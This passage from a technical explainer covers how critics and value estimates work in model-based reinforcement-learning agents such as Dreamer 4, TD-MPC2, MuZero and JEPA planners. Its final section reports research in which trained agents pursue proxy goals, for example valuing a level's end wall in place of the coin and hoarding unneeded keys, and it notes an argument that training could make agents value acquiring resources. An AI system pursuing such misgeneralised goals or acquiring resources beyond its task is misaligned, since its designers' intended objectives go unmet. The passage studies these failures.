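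The original Dreamer's critic also learned only from predicted rewards, and DreamerV3's mostly does. But both agents kept acting in the environment during training. If the actor sought out a state because of a false prediction of reward, the agent soon visited that state and recorded the real reward. Dreamer 4 gets no such feedback, and the section after next discusses the consequences.

Hafner and colleagues took several steps to keep Dreamer 4 realistic. They froze a copy of the policy head from the second phase as a *behavioural prior*, and penalised the trained policy more the further its action probabilities moved from the copy's. The penalty discourages the agent from behaving very differently from the human players, even where the critic's estimates favour doing so. They also designed the network so that the agent's task can affect the world model's predictions only through the agent's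 actions. To avoid optimistic predictions, they excluded sequences that end in success from the world model's training in the second phase, though they trained the policy head on them.

The policy head learns only from whether each lambda-return is above or below the value head's estimate, not from the size of the difference. An error in the critic therefore affects an action only if it changes the sign of that difference, and every error that does so has the same effect, whatever its size.

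To test Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues ran 1,000 one-hour episodes, each starting in a random world with an empty inventory. The agent made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent had obtained diamonds purely from recorded data. An agent based on Google's Gemma 3 and trained to imitate the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. DreamerV3 obtained diamonds in 0.4% of episodes, but the results aren't directly comparable because its episodes were half as long and it could craft items with simple commands instead of mouse movements.

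The most informative comparison for the critic is with Dreamer 4's own policy after the second phase. Training in imagination made the agent more successful and faster, with larger gains on harder items, so the critic and the reward head seem to have been accurate enough to be useful, at least close to recorded play. The test was also easier for the critic than the 20 minutes to a diamond might suggest, because a fixed sequence of prompts set the agent's next task and the critic estimated the reward for the current task only.

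### TD-MPC2's search at every step

TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, developed for robots and other systems with continuous actions, also has a policy network, but it searches before each action. Its name combines model-predictive control with temporal-difference learning, a common term for training a critic by bootstrapping. The critic Q(z, a) takes in a compressed state z together with an action a. The planner scores action sequences with the objective given earlier, using a horizon of three steps, learned predictions of the reward, and Q as the terminal value. For each decision, the planner goes through the following steps:

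1. It samples 512 action sequences. Most come from a bell-shaped probability distribution over actions, and the policy network proposes 24.
2. It simulates each sequence in the world model and calculates its score.
3. It takes the 64 best sequences and moves the distribution towards them, with more weight on the higher scores.
4. It repeats the procedure six times, or eight if the actions have 20 or more dimensions. The agent executes the first action and starts its next search from the plan it has just found.

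The planner thus compares about 3,000 candidates per decision, which gives it many chances to find an end state whose value the critic overestimates. Hansen and colleagues set the discount factor according to task length. When γ = 0.99, the critic accounts for 97% of the score under constant rewards, as calculated earlier. Their shorter robot-arm tasks use γ = 0.95, which lowers the critic's share to 86%.

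The critic trains on recorded experience. If an action earned the reward r and led to state z′, the target is

r + γ Q̄(z′, p(z′)),

where p(z′) is the policy network's action in that state and Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. TD-MPC2 trains five critics and uses the lower of two randomly chosen estimates in each target, to reduce bias. A one-step target contains even less reward than Dreamer's lambda-return: at γ = 0.99, the critic's own estimate makes up 99% of it under constant rewards. But that reward is the one the environment actually paid. The learned reward predictor comes in only when the planner scores its simulated steps. TD-MPC2's critic is therefore closer than Dreamer 4's to one that learns from a fixed cost.

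The target uses the policy network's choice of next action, but the agent will search again and may well find a better one. The terminal value therefore estimates the return the policy network would get after the horizon, which may differ from what the planner would get.

The critic also helps determine what the agent's states represent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that TD-MPC2 trains its model to predict the next compressed state, the reward and the value, rather than to reconstruct its observations. The compressed state may therefore leave out details that these predictions don't need on the training data. In Dreamer, by contrast, experiments with DreamerV3 indicate that performance depends mainly on the training signal from reconstructing observations.

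A correction to TD-MPC2's critic would affect the agent's very next decision, whereas Dreamer would first have to retrain its actor. Corrections are also frequent in ordinary training, because TD-MPC2 updates its networks once for every step in the environment. If an end state turns out worse than the critic estimated, the recorded rewards will tend to lower the estimate. The largest TD-MPC2 models didn't get such corrections, because Hansen and colleagues trained them on a fixed dataset of 545 million steps from 80 tasks. Such models can resume learning in an environment, however. In a separate test, Hansen and colleagues trained a smaller model on 70 tasks and then let it practise ten new ones. After a small amount of experience on the new tasks, it did about twice as well as an agent that started from scratch.

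Hansen and colleagues found that TD-MPC2 performed better overall than DreamerV3 on 104 continuous-control tasks. They acknowledge that DreamerV3 does well in games with discrete actions, which TD-MPC2 was not built to handle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, although the agent's reliability in deployment remains an open problem. Because the two agents differ in many other ways, these results do not settle whether it is better to use a critic during training or at every decision.

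### Tree search in MuZero

MuZero, a DeepMind agent for board games and Atari video games, uses its value estimates in a tree search. From the current position, it explores possible action sequences in a learned model. At each new position, a network estimates the position's value and how promising each next action is. The search passes the value estimate back along the branch, adds any predicted rewards, and averages it with the branch's other estimates. It then explores branches with high averages more, and the agent generally plays the most explored move. An overrated position can therefore attract more search, but searching beyond it produces further estimates that may lower the average. Hansen and colleagues suggest this kind of search as a way to extend TD-MPC2 to discrete actions.

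The table below compares the agents during training. If designers stop training any of these agents, its critic no longer changes.

| Agent | What the critic learns from | Where the critic affects behaviour | Does it keep learning as the agent acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer (2019) | Predicted rewards on imagined trajectories, plus its own estimates | Only through the training of the actor | Yes |
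| DreamerV3 | The same, plus recorded rewards at a lower weight | Only through the training of the actor | Yes |
| Dreamer 4 | Rewards from a learned reward head on imagined trajectories, plus its own estimates | Only through the training of the policy head | No, training ends before the agent first plays |
| TD-MPC2 | Recorded rewards, plus its own estimates | At the end of every candidate sequence, and through the policy network that proposes some of them | Yes for single tasks; no for the large models trained on fixed data |
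| MuZero | Game results or recorded rewards, plus estimates from its own search in Atari games | At every new position in the search tree | Yes |

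## LeCun's trainable critic and the terminal costs of JEPA planners

Dreamer and TD-MPC2 score simulated states with a reward predictor learned from experience. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an agent that scores imagined states directly with a fixed basic cost and uses a trained critic only to forecast later costs. The paper reports no experiments with this design, so much of what follows is worked out from its formulas. Researchers have since built planners around the kind of world model LeCun recommends, but most of these planners omit both the fixed cost and the critic and measure the distance to a goal instead.

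### The cost module

The agent's cost module turns a state into a single number, which LeCun calls energy and describes as the agent's level of discomfort. It is the sum of an intrinsic cost IC and a trainable cost TC, the critic:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u_1 IC_1(s) + … + u_k IC_k(s)

TC(s) = v_1 TC_1(s) + … + v_l TC_l(s)

Each submodule gives the agent one drive. For the delivery robot, IC_1 could penalize an undelivered parcel and IC_2 could penalize touching a pedestrian. LeCun's examples of penalized conditions include excessive force on a robot's body, low energy reserves and, as a counterpart to empathy, the pain of nearby humans. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. Another module, the *configurator*, prepares the agent for each task and sets the weights u and v.

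LeCun requires that neither learning nor outside modification can change the intrinsic cost, to prevent "behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He expects agents of this kind to be controllable, but *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that this depends on solving a hard problem with the intrinsic cost module. The functions IC_1 to IC_k are fixed, but the configurator sets their weights, so it could make a robot indifferent to collisions by setting u_2 to zero.

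The agent plans by model-predictive control. It can also train a reactive policy to copy the planner's choices, then act from that policy without using the cost module. Such a policy, like Dreamer's actor, would keep the effects of an error in the critic even after someone corrected the critic.

### Forecasts, subgoals and demonstrations

While the agent plans, it stores states in memory together with their times and intrinsic costs. To train the critic, it retrieves a state s_τ and the intrinsic cost recorded δ steps later, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error

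‖IC(s_(τ+δ)) − TC(s_τ)‖².

LeCun presents this as the simplest scheme and allows for others, such as predicting the expected sum of discounted future costs. The stored states may be imagined, so the world model's errors can affect this critic, but there is no learned reward head that could introduce more.

A critic trained to minimize squared error learns the average cost that followed similar states. If passing within half a metre of a pedestrian led to a collision three steps later in 2% of the robot's recorded cases, and a collision has a cost of 500 points, the critic predicts a cost of 10 points for every such pass. The average depends on how the robot drove when those cases were recorded.

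The critic's forecast also depends on how the configurator had set the weights, because the memory stores only the weighted sum of the intrinsic costs. If the configurator doubles the collision weight near a school, the intrinsic cost of a collision doubles immediately, but the critic keeps predicting collision costs at the old weight until it is retrained. Designers could avoid this by training a separate critic submodule for each intrinsic cost, so that the configurator could change the weights on a cost and its submodule together.

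LeCun gives the critic two roles. It anticipates long-term outcomes with as little use as possible of the world model, which takes a lot of compute to run. It also lets the configurator direct the agent to subgoals through a learned cost. On a long trip, for example, the configurator might raise the weight of a submodule that assigns a low cost to being at the next bridge.

A submodule of this second sort is no longer just a forecast of intrinsic cost, because the robot's intrinsic cost is the same on the bridge as on the road before it. Designers can check a forecast against the cost the agent later records, but the bridge submodule makes no prediction they could check this way. They can only check whether heading for the bridge lowered the cost of the whole trip. If the configurator fails to lower the submodule's weight once the robot reaches the bridge, staying there may give the robot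 a lower total cost than moving on.

An agent can also learn critic submodules from demonstrations. It uses *inverse reinforcement learning* to infer an objective that experts' behaviour seems to optimise, then adds that objective to the critic. The inferred objective matches the robot's intrinsic cost only to the extent that the experts cared about the same things. Couriers with heavy trolleys prefer entrances with ramps, and a robot that learned from them might prefer ramps too, although ramps aren't part of its intrinsic cost.

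### How often the planner counts each cost

The planners in earlier sections consult the critic once, at the end of the simulation. LeCun's planner generally adds up C over all T simulated steps:

F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]).

The critic is part of C, so it influences the score at every step. Suppose T = 10 and the critic perfectly predicts the intrinsic cost three steps ahead, so TC(s[t]) = IC(s[t+3]). The intrinsic terms then cover steps 1 to 10, and the critic's terms cover steps 4 to 13. Costs at steps 4 to 10 count twice, those at steps 1 to 3 and 11 to 13 count once, and later costs don't count.

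The uneven weights can change a decision even when the critic makes no errors. For example, plan A costs 5 points at step 2, plan B costs 3 points at step 6, and they are otherwise identical. Plan B has the lower cost, but the planner counts it twice, scores B at 6, and chooses A. Five steps earlier, the same costs would have fallen at steps 7 and 11, and the planner would have scored A at 10 and B at 3. The robot therefore starts on plan B and later switches to plan A.

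In practice the two counts of a cost would often differ. The intrinsic terms reflect what the world model predicts for this particular plan, whereas the critic predicts from a single state the cost that usually followed it. If a plan passes close to a pedestrian and then swerves, the simulation may show no collision, but the critic still adds its 10 points. That penalty could protect the robot from an overconfident world model, or make it avoid a safe manoeuvre. LeCun notes that the state may include information about the agent's actions, which would let the critic take the swerve into account.

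A critic's error also counts once for each step on which it occurs. Suppose the critic has learned that the parcel is usually gone three steps after the robot reaches a wheelchair ramp, so it predicts a cost of 0 there instead of 1. If a plan reaches the neighbour's ramp at step 3 and waits there until step 10, the error lowers the plan's total cost by 8 points. If the planner used the critic only at the last step, the error would lower the total by 1 point. A kerb on the way that added 4 points would then deter the robot, but it would not if the planner used the critic at every step.

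A longer prediction horizon removes the double counting. If the critic predicts the cost ten steps ahead, the intrinsic terms cover steps 1 to 10 and the critic's terms cover steps 11 to 20, so each of these costs counts once. Costs after step 20 are still left out.

Predicting a discounted sum brings in all later costs but makes the repetition worse. Let TC(s[t]) = γ IC(s[t+1]) + γ² IC(s[t+2]) + …. A cost at step m of the simulation now appears in its own intrinsic term and in the critic's estimate for every earlier simulated state, so its weight is

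1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(m−1).

With γ = 0.99, a cost at step 1 has a weight of 1 and a cost at step 10 a weight of 9.6. The weights then fall slowly, to 3.5 at step 110. If the intrinsic cost is the same at every step, the critic accounts for 99% of the total, compared with 90% in a conventional planner with the same horizon and discount factor. The designer can avoid this repeated counting by adding the discounted critic only at step T, which is the usual terminal value.

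These problems may reflect the brevity of a sketch more than a considered choice. LeCun writes only that the total is "generally" a sum over time steps. A diagram caption also gives the critic's prediction as C(s_τ) instead of TC(s_τ), though the C probably stands for "critic". If the caption were taken literally, the critic would learn to predict the difference between the later cost and the present one, and the planner would count steps 4 to 13 once each and ignore the first three.

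### Distance to a goal representation

The same paper recommends a type of world model called a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. An encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, its *representation*, and a predictor forecasts the representation that will follow a given action, so the model never has to predict pixels. Much of the recent work uses LeWorldModel (LeWM), a small JEPA from 2026 that LeCun co-authored. Its representations contain 192 numbers.

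A typical JEPA planner has no intrinsic cost and no critic. The user supplies a picture of the goal, which the encoder converts to a representation z_g. The planner searches much as TD-MPC2 does, but it scores each action sequence only by the squared distance between the last predicted representation and the goal's:

‖ẑ_H − z_g‖².

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reviews several planners of this kind, including Meta's V-JEPA 2, and finds that all of them use such a distance. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) starts from a version that averages squared differences over 256 image patches, each represented by 1,280 numbers.

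The terminal term is therefore the entire score. It uses a fixed formula to compare the outputs of an encoder that was trained to make its representations predictable. That training doesn't require the distance between two representations to reflect how many actions separate the states. If the designers want the agent to reach the goal quickly, their intrinsic cost is 1 point per step until it arrives, and the planner uses the distance in place of a critic trained to predict that cost.

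### Failures of the fixed distance

In the TwoRoom task, a dot must travel between two rooms through a doorway. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, tested LeWM on 100 long trips, half of which crossed the dividing wall. With the plain distance, the agent reached its goal on 7.0% of the trips. In a representative episode, it stopped near the wall.

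Li and colleagues then trained a small network to predict how many steps apart two states were, using pairs from recorded trajectories. They used the predicted number of steps between the final simulated state and the goal as the terminal cost, and left the world model and the search unchanged. Success rose to 96.7%, even though the network's training data excluded every trajectory used in the test. In the representative episode, the agent now went through the doorway. With a network trained on shuffled step counts, the agent succeeded on no trips, so the improvement depended on what the network had learned.

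The wall explains only part of the original failure, because with the plain distance the agent also succeeded on just 10% of trips within a single room. Li and colleagues found that a linear formula could recover the dot's position from the representation to within about two pixels, but the directions that carry the position accounted for less than 1% of the squared distance. On a related set of trips, planning with those directions alone succeeded 90.8% of the time, compared with 1.7% for planning with all the others. Distance along the position directions doesn't account for the wall either, so most of the failure seems to have come from the other directions. A larger search, with 1,000 candidates per round instead of 300 and twice as many rounds, succeeded on only 2.5% of trips.

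You et al. mapped the distance across the TwoRoom floor. For one start and goal, it was good at ranking positions up to 12 pixels from the goal, but over the whole floor it correlated slightly negatively with the length of the actual route. Some areas far from the goal had much lower values than their surroundings. In every failed episode, the agent became trapped in one region.

They fixed this without training anything. Their method links each recorded representation to its nearest neighbours and measures the shortest path through the resulting network. For goals 75 steps away, success rose from 27% to 95%. The method also beat the plain distance when they replaced the learned predictor with the real simulator, so world-model error can't be the sole cause of the problem.

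You et al. conclude that the representations lie near a curved surface, so two points can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface. Li et al. blame the small weight on position. Both explanations can be true, since a surface can bend mainly in directions that have little to do with position.

Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, examined how the search contributes. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, the search found a plan with a distance cost of 4.40, lower than the 4.75 for an expert's actions, but the plan's largest action was 2.32 times the size of the expert's. Their planner, LEAP, starts from actions proposed by a network trained on demonstrations and refines them using the gradient of the cost. Besides distance, the cost includes a penalty for any mismatch between the goal's numerical description,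 such as positions, and the description that a trained decoder extracts from the last two predicted representations.

LEAP averaged 94.8% over four tasks, against 77.5% for LeWM's usual planner. The improvement came mostly from the search. In a set of 50 trials per task, LeWM's planner averaged 77.0%, LEAP's search with the plain distance averaged 91.0%, and adding the decoded term brought the average to 96.5%. The decoded term alone averaged 52.0%. LEAP also needs a numerical description of the goal, which a picture doesn't supply.

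Its results also show that performance can be sensitive to how costs are weighted. On Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, LEAP succeeded in 86% of trials without the decoded term. Giving that term a weight of 1 or 3 lowered success to 68%, while a weight of 10 raised it to 92%. A configurator that adjusted LeCun's weights while the agent ran would have to account for such effects.

### Training the terminal cost

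The step-predicting network of Li and colleagues is nearly a critic. If each step adds 1 to the cost until the agent reaches the goal, the number of steps remaining is the total future cost, at least for an agent that behaves like the one in the recordings. Several groups have trained terminal costs on this principle.

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, a January paper with LeCun as a co-author, trained the encoder itself to make distance meaningful. They define the value of state s for goal g as

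V(s, g) = −‖E(s) − E(g)‖,

where E is the encoder, and train it towards the target −1 + γ V(s′, g), where s′ is the next recorded state. This is bootstrapping, with a fixed cost of 1 per step and no learned reward. Their recordings came from random movement, which usually takes a roundabout route. They therefore used a loss that punishes underestimates of the value more than overestimates, so that the estimates lean towards the best outcomes in the data. Destrade and colleagues acknowledge that this method is biased in random environments. One lucky outcome can make a risky state look good.

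They tested the planner in a room with a wall and a door, using one dataset with small movements and one with large movements, and in mazes whose layouts it had not seen in training. The best encoder trained only for prediction succeeded in 55%, 89% and 54% of these tests, respectively. The value-trained encoder did better in the room, at 63% and 94%, but slightly worse in the mazes, at 49%. A version whose distance could differ by direction scored higher than both on all three, at 71%, 96% and 63%. Training the encoder for value and prediction at the same time gave lower scores than training it for value alone, at 61%, 85% and 43%.

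Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Temporal-Distance-JEPA*, train LeWM with an additional cost that predicts step counts and can depend on direction. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains a more conventional critic by bootstrapping on recorded data and applies it only to the final state. *DWM* (2026) keeps the plain distance for tasks where it is informative, but for a ball-in-cup task it scores the whole simulated path with a trained success predictor.

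*Traj-LeWM* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also scores the whole path, as LeCun's critic does. Its trained cost takes in each predicted state, the change to the next state, and the remaining difference from the goal, and averages its outputs over the simulation. It is trained on comparisons to give an expert's trajectory a lower cost than the same trajectory with the wrong goal, a version with noise added to its middle states, or one of the planner's own failures. None of these targets is an intrinsic cost, so the trained cost is closer to the critic LeCun describes inferring from demonstrations than to the one that forecasts intrinsic cost. The planner adds this cost to the plain distance from the goal.

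The table shows success rates in per cent, first with the plain distance and then with each study's method. In the Cube task, a robot arm moves a cube.

| Study | What scores a plan | Push-T | Cube | Reacher | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | TwoRoom: predicted number of steps to the goal. Push-T: distance plus a cost trained on the simulator's true states | 40 → 53 | – | – | 7 → 97 |
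| You and colleagues, farthest goals | Path length through recorded representations | up 15 points | up 16 points | 81 → 100 | 27 → 95 |
| Pham and Bera | Distance plus decoded state, with a different search | 88 → 90 | 62 → 100 | 75 → 89 | 85 → 100 |
| Huang and colleagues | Distance plus trained path cost | 96 → 99 | 74 → 88 | 86 → 93 | 87 → 94 |

On TwoRoom alone, the plain distance scores from 7% to 87% in the table, and Bai and Xiong report 97.4% for it in their own tests. The studies set different distances between start and goal and different step limits, so the size of a gain in one study is weak evidence of how its method would compare with another's. In the two studies that compared nearby and distant goals, the plain distance did worse on distant ones. You et al. found this in all four tasks, and Li et al. found that its success rate on Push-T fell from 88% for goals 25 steps away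 to 16% for goals 75 steps away.

Huang and colleagues also tested their planner on a real robot arm. It reached 14 of 20 goals and collided twice, while LeWM reached 10 and collided four times. They regard this as preliminary evidence, and with so few trials the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Failures of the trained costs

A trained cost, unlike a fixed formula, depends on its training data. When Li and colleagues trained their network on recordings with few passages through the doorway, success fell to zero. Adding more doorway examples restored it to 100%. The network partly worked when they moved the door along the same wall, but failed when they rotated the wall. They ran these tests on a single trained model, so the exact figures may not generalize. Success also depended on the range of the training pairs. It averaged 37% on one set of trips when the pairs were at most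 50 steps apart, compared with 97.5% when they could span a whole episode.

Distant goals are hard to plan for even with good coverage. Destrade and colleagues attribute part of their planner's errors to having few training examples with distant goals, and part to discounting. If each step costs 1 point, moving one step closer to a goal d steps away improves the discounted value by about γ^d. With γ = 0.99, this is 0.90 points at 10 steps but only 0.05 at 300, so a small error in the estimates can hide which direction is better. The fixed distance also fails far from the goal, but this is because it was never designed to measure progress there.

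Accuracy on recorded states doesn't guarantee good planning either. On Push-T recordings held out from training, Bai and Xiong's cost ranked pairs of states by the number of steps between them with a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.65 for the plain distance. They still use the plain distance when planning on Push-T and Cube, because they find that it handles contact between objects better. Their training helped indirectly, since planning with the distance between the retrained representations raised success on Cube by 14.2 percentage points.

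Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Averaged over the four tasks, their planner succeeded 80.3% of the time with the trained path cost alone, 89.0% with the distance alone and 93.5% with both. On Push-T, it succeeded 78% of the time with the trained cost alone and 98% with the distance alone. The trained cost was clearly better than the distance only on Reacher. Li and colleagues also combined the plain distance with a trained cost on Push-T, but their trained cost learned from the simulator's true states. The combination improved the ranking of plans much more than the success rate, which suggests that errors in the world model or in handling contact were the main remaining limit on success.

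*VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) provides the clearest case of a trained value that fails under search. It drops the requirement that a world model predict the next representation, and trains the model's imagined states only to yield the right value. A recorded trajectory that reaches a goal after d steps gives that value directly, as −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ), so the critic needs no bootstrapping. On 17 datasets where the agent observes the state directly, VPFlow averaged 63.2%, compared with 32.9% for the best method tested without a world model. On 13 image datasets, it averaged 37.6%, compared with 27.5%.

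VPFlow's planner consults the critic at every simulated step, but it adds up changes in value instead of the values themselves. Each step contributes

r_t + γ V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t).

If the planner discounts these contributions by γ per step, the intermediate values cancel. This leaves the ordinary objective with a terminal value, minus the value of the current state, which is the same for every plan. LeCun's planner could use its critic this way throughout a simulation without counting any cost twice. VPFlow can also discount the contributions more steeply, so that some of the intermediate estimates still affect the score.

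The planner also limits which plans it considers. A policy trained on the recordings turns random numbers into action sequences, and VPFlow searches over the random numbers, so its candidates tend to resemble recorded behaviour. Hu and Xu compared this with a search over the actions themselves. Averaged over all 30 datasets, the policy succeeded 28.0% of the time without search, 52.1% with VPFlow's search and 10.0% with the search over actions. Hu and Xu attribute the low success of searching over actions to actions unlike those in the data, for which the estimated progress towards the goal is unreliable. The estimate depends on both the critic and the world model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the error came from each.

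## How a critic comes to value the wrong thing

A critic's training data determine its estimates only for states like those in the data. Many functions usually fit the data equally well but can give very different estimates in new situations, and this causes some of a critic's mistakes. Other mistakes come from the training targets, which depend on how the agent used to behave and often on the critic's own earlier estimates.

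### Features that always accompanied reward

Langosco and colleagues trained their coin-fetching agent in CoinRun, a game whose levels run from left to right. In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. A much simpler critic, with only two features, is enough to show what can go wrong:

V̂ = w_c x_c + w_w x_w.

Here x_c is 1 if the agent is next to a coin, and x_w is 2 if it is next to the end wall, perhaps because the wall takes up more of the screen. Otherwise they are 0. The critic learns the weights w_c and w_w. In training, the agent is always next to both objects or neither, and being next to both leads to a return of 10. The critic therefore fits its data perfectly if

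w_c + 2w_w = 10.

The weights (10, 0) satisfy this equation by giving all the credit to the coin, and (0, 5) satisfy it by giving all the credit to the wall. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the size of its feature, so w_w grows twice as fast as w_c. Starting from zero, it ends at (2, 4), the only perfect fit in which w_w is twice w_c. A lone coin scores 2 × 1 = 2, and a lone wall scores 4 × 2 = 8. The wall feature is twice as large as the coin feature but gets four times the credit, because its size affects both its weight and the number that weight multiplies.

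Suppose a planner uses this critic, and its fixed intrinsic cost gives a reward of 10 for collecting a coin. The coin and the wall lie in opposite directions, and the planner does not discount. If the coin is within the planning horizon, the plan that collects it scores 10 and the plan that ends at the wall scores 8, so the planner takes the coin. If the coin lies one step past the horizon, the best plan in that direction ends next to the coin, where the critic's estimate is 2. The planner goes to the wall instead. It then stays there, because waiting at the wall still scores 8 even though no reward arrives.

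Simulating the reward doesn't always protect the agent. In a corner where two such walls meet, x_w might be 4 and the critic's estimate 16, so the planner would ignore a coin that it could simulate collecting. The protection also depends on the cost being fixed. TD-MPC2 scores its simulated steps with a learned reward predictor, and a predictor with the same two features and training data would predict a reward of only 2 for a lone coin.

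Neural networks learn their own features, so their proxies are harder to predict. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, either because networks tend to learn simpler features or because the proxy occurs more often than the reward. In one of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had identified the goal equally well in training, so the preference for colour must have come from the network and the training method.

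### CoinRun's critic and actor

The maze result concerns the agent's behaviour, but Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun agent's critic directly. They had trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, and the only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. They used *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which uses the critic to train the actor much as DreamerV3 does. The actor and the critic shared the layers that process the image but were otherwise separate networks.

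The researchers compared the critic's average output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin visible. The output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In terms of the simple example, the critic had ended up close to (0, 5).

They also calculated how strongly each pixel affected the estimate. In the resulting maps, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They warn that these maps are hard to interpret, since dangerous buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the estimate, and that the coin might still have some influence. The comparison of images is better evidence because it directly measures the coin's effect on the estimate.

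Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to find out whether the actor had learned the same proxy as the critic. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through every time. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. An actor that sought the states its critic valued most would have stopped there or turned back. They conclude that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall.

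With a solid wall, these two proxies lead to the same behaviour. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and found their agent jumping against the wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it. Over 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, the agent collected 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved right collected 55.50%, and the researchers think the agent may have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and other obstacles. They were also promoting a proprietary remedy, but this comparison does not depend on it.

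None of these agents planned, so only some of the results are relevant to a planner. PPO trains its critic on rewards that the agent has received, much as TD-MPC2 does, so a planner's critic could learn to value the wall in the same way. But the actor's behaviour is a poor guide to what a planner would do. A planner that used the CoinRun critic for its terminal values would choose plans that end where the critic's estimate is highest. With no coin within its horizon, it should therefore stop at the permeable wall that the actor ran through. No published experiment seems to have tested this prediction.

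Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value function. This applies to Dreamer, which chooses actions using its actor alone, so checking or correcting its critic would not be enough to establish what the agent will do.

### Means that score like ends

The wall never helped the agent get the coin, but a critic can also overrate something that was useful in training, because its output is a single number. That number may be high because a reward is imminent or because the agent has acquired something that usually leads to one. The planner adds the estimate to its simulated rewards in the same way in both cases.

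Suppose an agent gets 10 points for each chest it opens, and every chest uses up a key. In the training levels there are more chests than keys, so nearly every key eventually opens a chest. The critic learns to count 9 points for each key the agent holds and 7 for each key on the floor, with the shortfall from 10 reflecting the delay. In a new level, the agent holds three keys, three chests remain, and three more keys lie on the floor. Its horizon is long enough to open one chest or pick up one key:

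- Opening a chest earns 10 and leaves two keys in hand and three on the floor, which the critic values at 2 × 9 + 3 × 7 = 39. The total is 49.
- Picking up a key earns nothing yet and leaves four keys in hand and two on the floor, which the critic values at 4 × 9 + 2 × 7 = 50.

The planner therefore picks up the key, although the agent already has enough keys for all the chests, and it keeps collecting keys until none are left on the floor. Opening a chest then earns 10 and uses up a key valued at 9, which is better than doing nothing, so the agent opens the chests, having lost only time. If the critic valued a key in hand at more than 10, the agent would never open a chest, though accurate returns from the training levels would not lead to such an estimate.

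An experiment called Keys and Chests produced similar behaviour in an agent that did not plan. Langosco and colleagues trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and rewarded it only for opening chests. They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally, it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it had collected.

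This is evidence only about behaviour, because Langosco and colleagues did not report the critic's estimates in these mazes. The critic may have overvalued spare keys, or the actor may have learned to collect them even though the critic did not overvalue them. The CoinRun result makes the second explanation plausible. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys partly because it came across keys more often than rewards.

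Different training levels expose these two kinds of mistake. Placing the coin at random shows that the wall is worthless without it. Placing the keys at random would not help, because a key leads to a reward wherever the agent finds it, as long as chests remain unopened. Exposing the mistake about keys requires levels with more keys than chests. Ngo and colleagues raise a broader version of this problem. Many real tasks require an agent to acquire resources, so training could consistently reinforce acquiring them as a goal. A critic trained on such tasks might keep valuing extra resources after the agent had enough. This argument is an extrapolation rather than an experimental finding.

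### Estimates that assume the agent's past policy

A state's value depends on what the agent does next, so a critic that accurately predicts past returns can still misjudge the returns the agent would get now. Suppose the delivery robot used to keep changing course among the stalls of a market square and took two minutes to cross it. After its designers improve the world model, it could cross in 20 seconds. The critic still predicts a loss of 240 points for crossing, although the robot would now lose only 40. It would lose 100 by going around the square, so it takes the detour.

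Estimates can also become too favourable. If the robot used to slow down at a blind corner and now takes it at full speed, the critic's estimate of the collision risk there is too low. Nothing about the corner has changed, and the critic may have predicted the earlier returns perfectly.

In TD-MPC2, the critic estimates the policy network's returns but learns from data the planner collects. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *TD-M(PC)²* that this mismatch is a major source of error. If the policy network proposes an action the planner would not have taken, the data doesn't show what follows, and the critic has to extrapolate. Because the policy network is trained to choose the actions the critic rates most highly, it tends to select those whose returns the critic has overestimated.

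Lin and colleagues measured the error by running the policy network without the planner for 100 episodes and comparing its returns with the critic's estimates. The critic overestimated the return by 15% for a simulated hopper that had to stand, by 231% for a trotting dog and by 2,159% for a running humanoid. The percentages for difficult tasks may be so large partly because the policy network's actual returns were very low. In support of their explanation, they found that performance on the complex humanoid tasks improved considerably when they trained the policy network to stay close to the planner's recorded actions.

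In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) found that TD-MPC2's critic for a running dog overestimated returns early in training but underestimated them by the end. The errors were also smaller than those Lin and colleagues had found. Spieler and Behnke suggest that the mechanism may be more complex than systematic overestimation.

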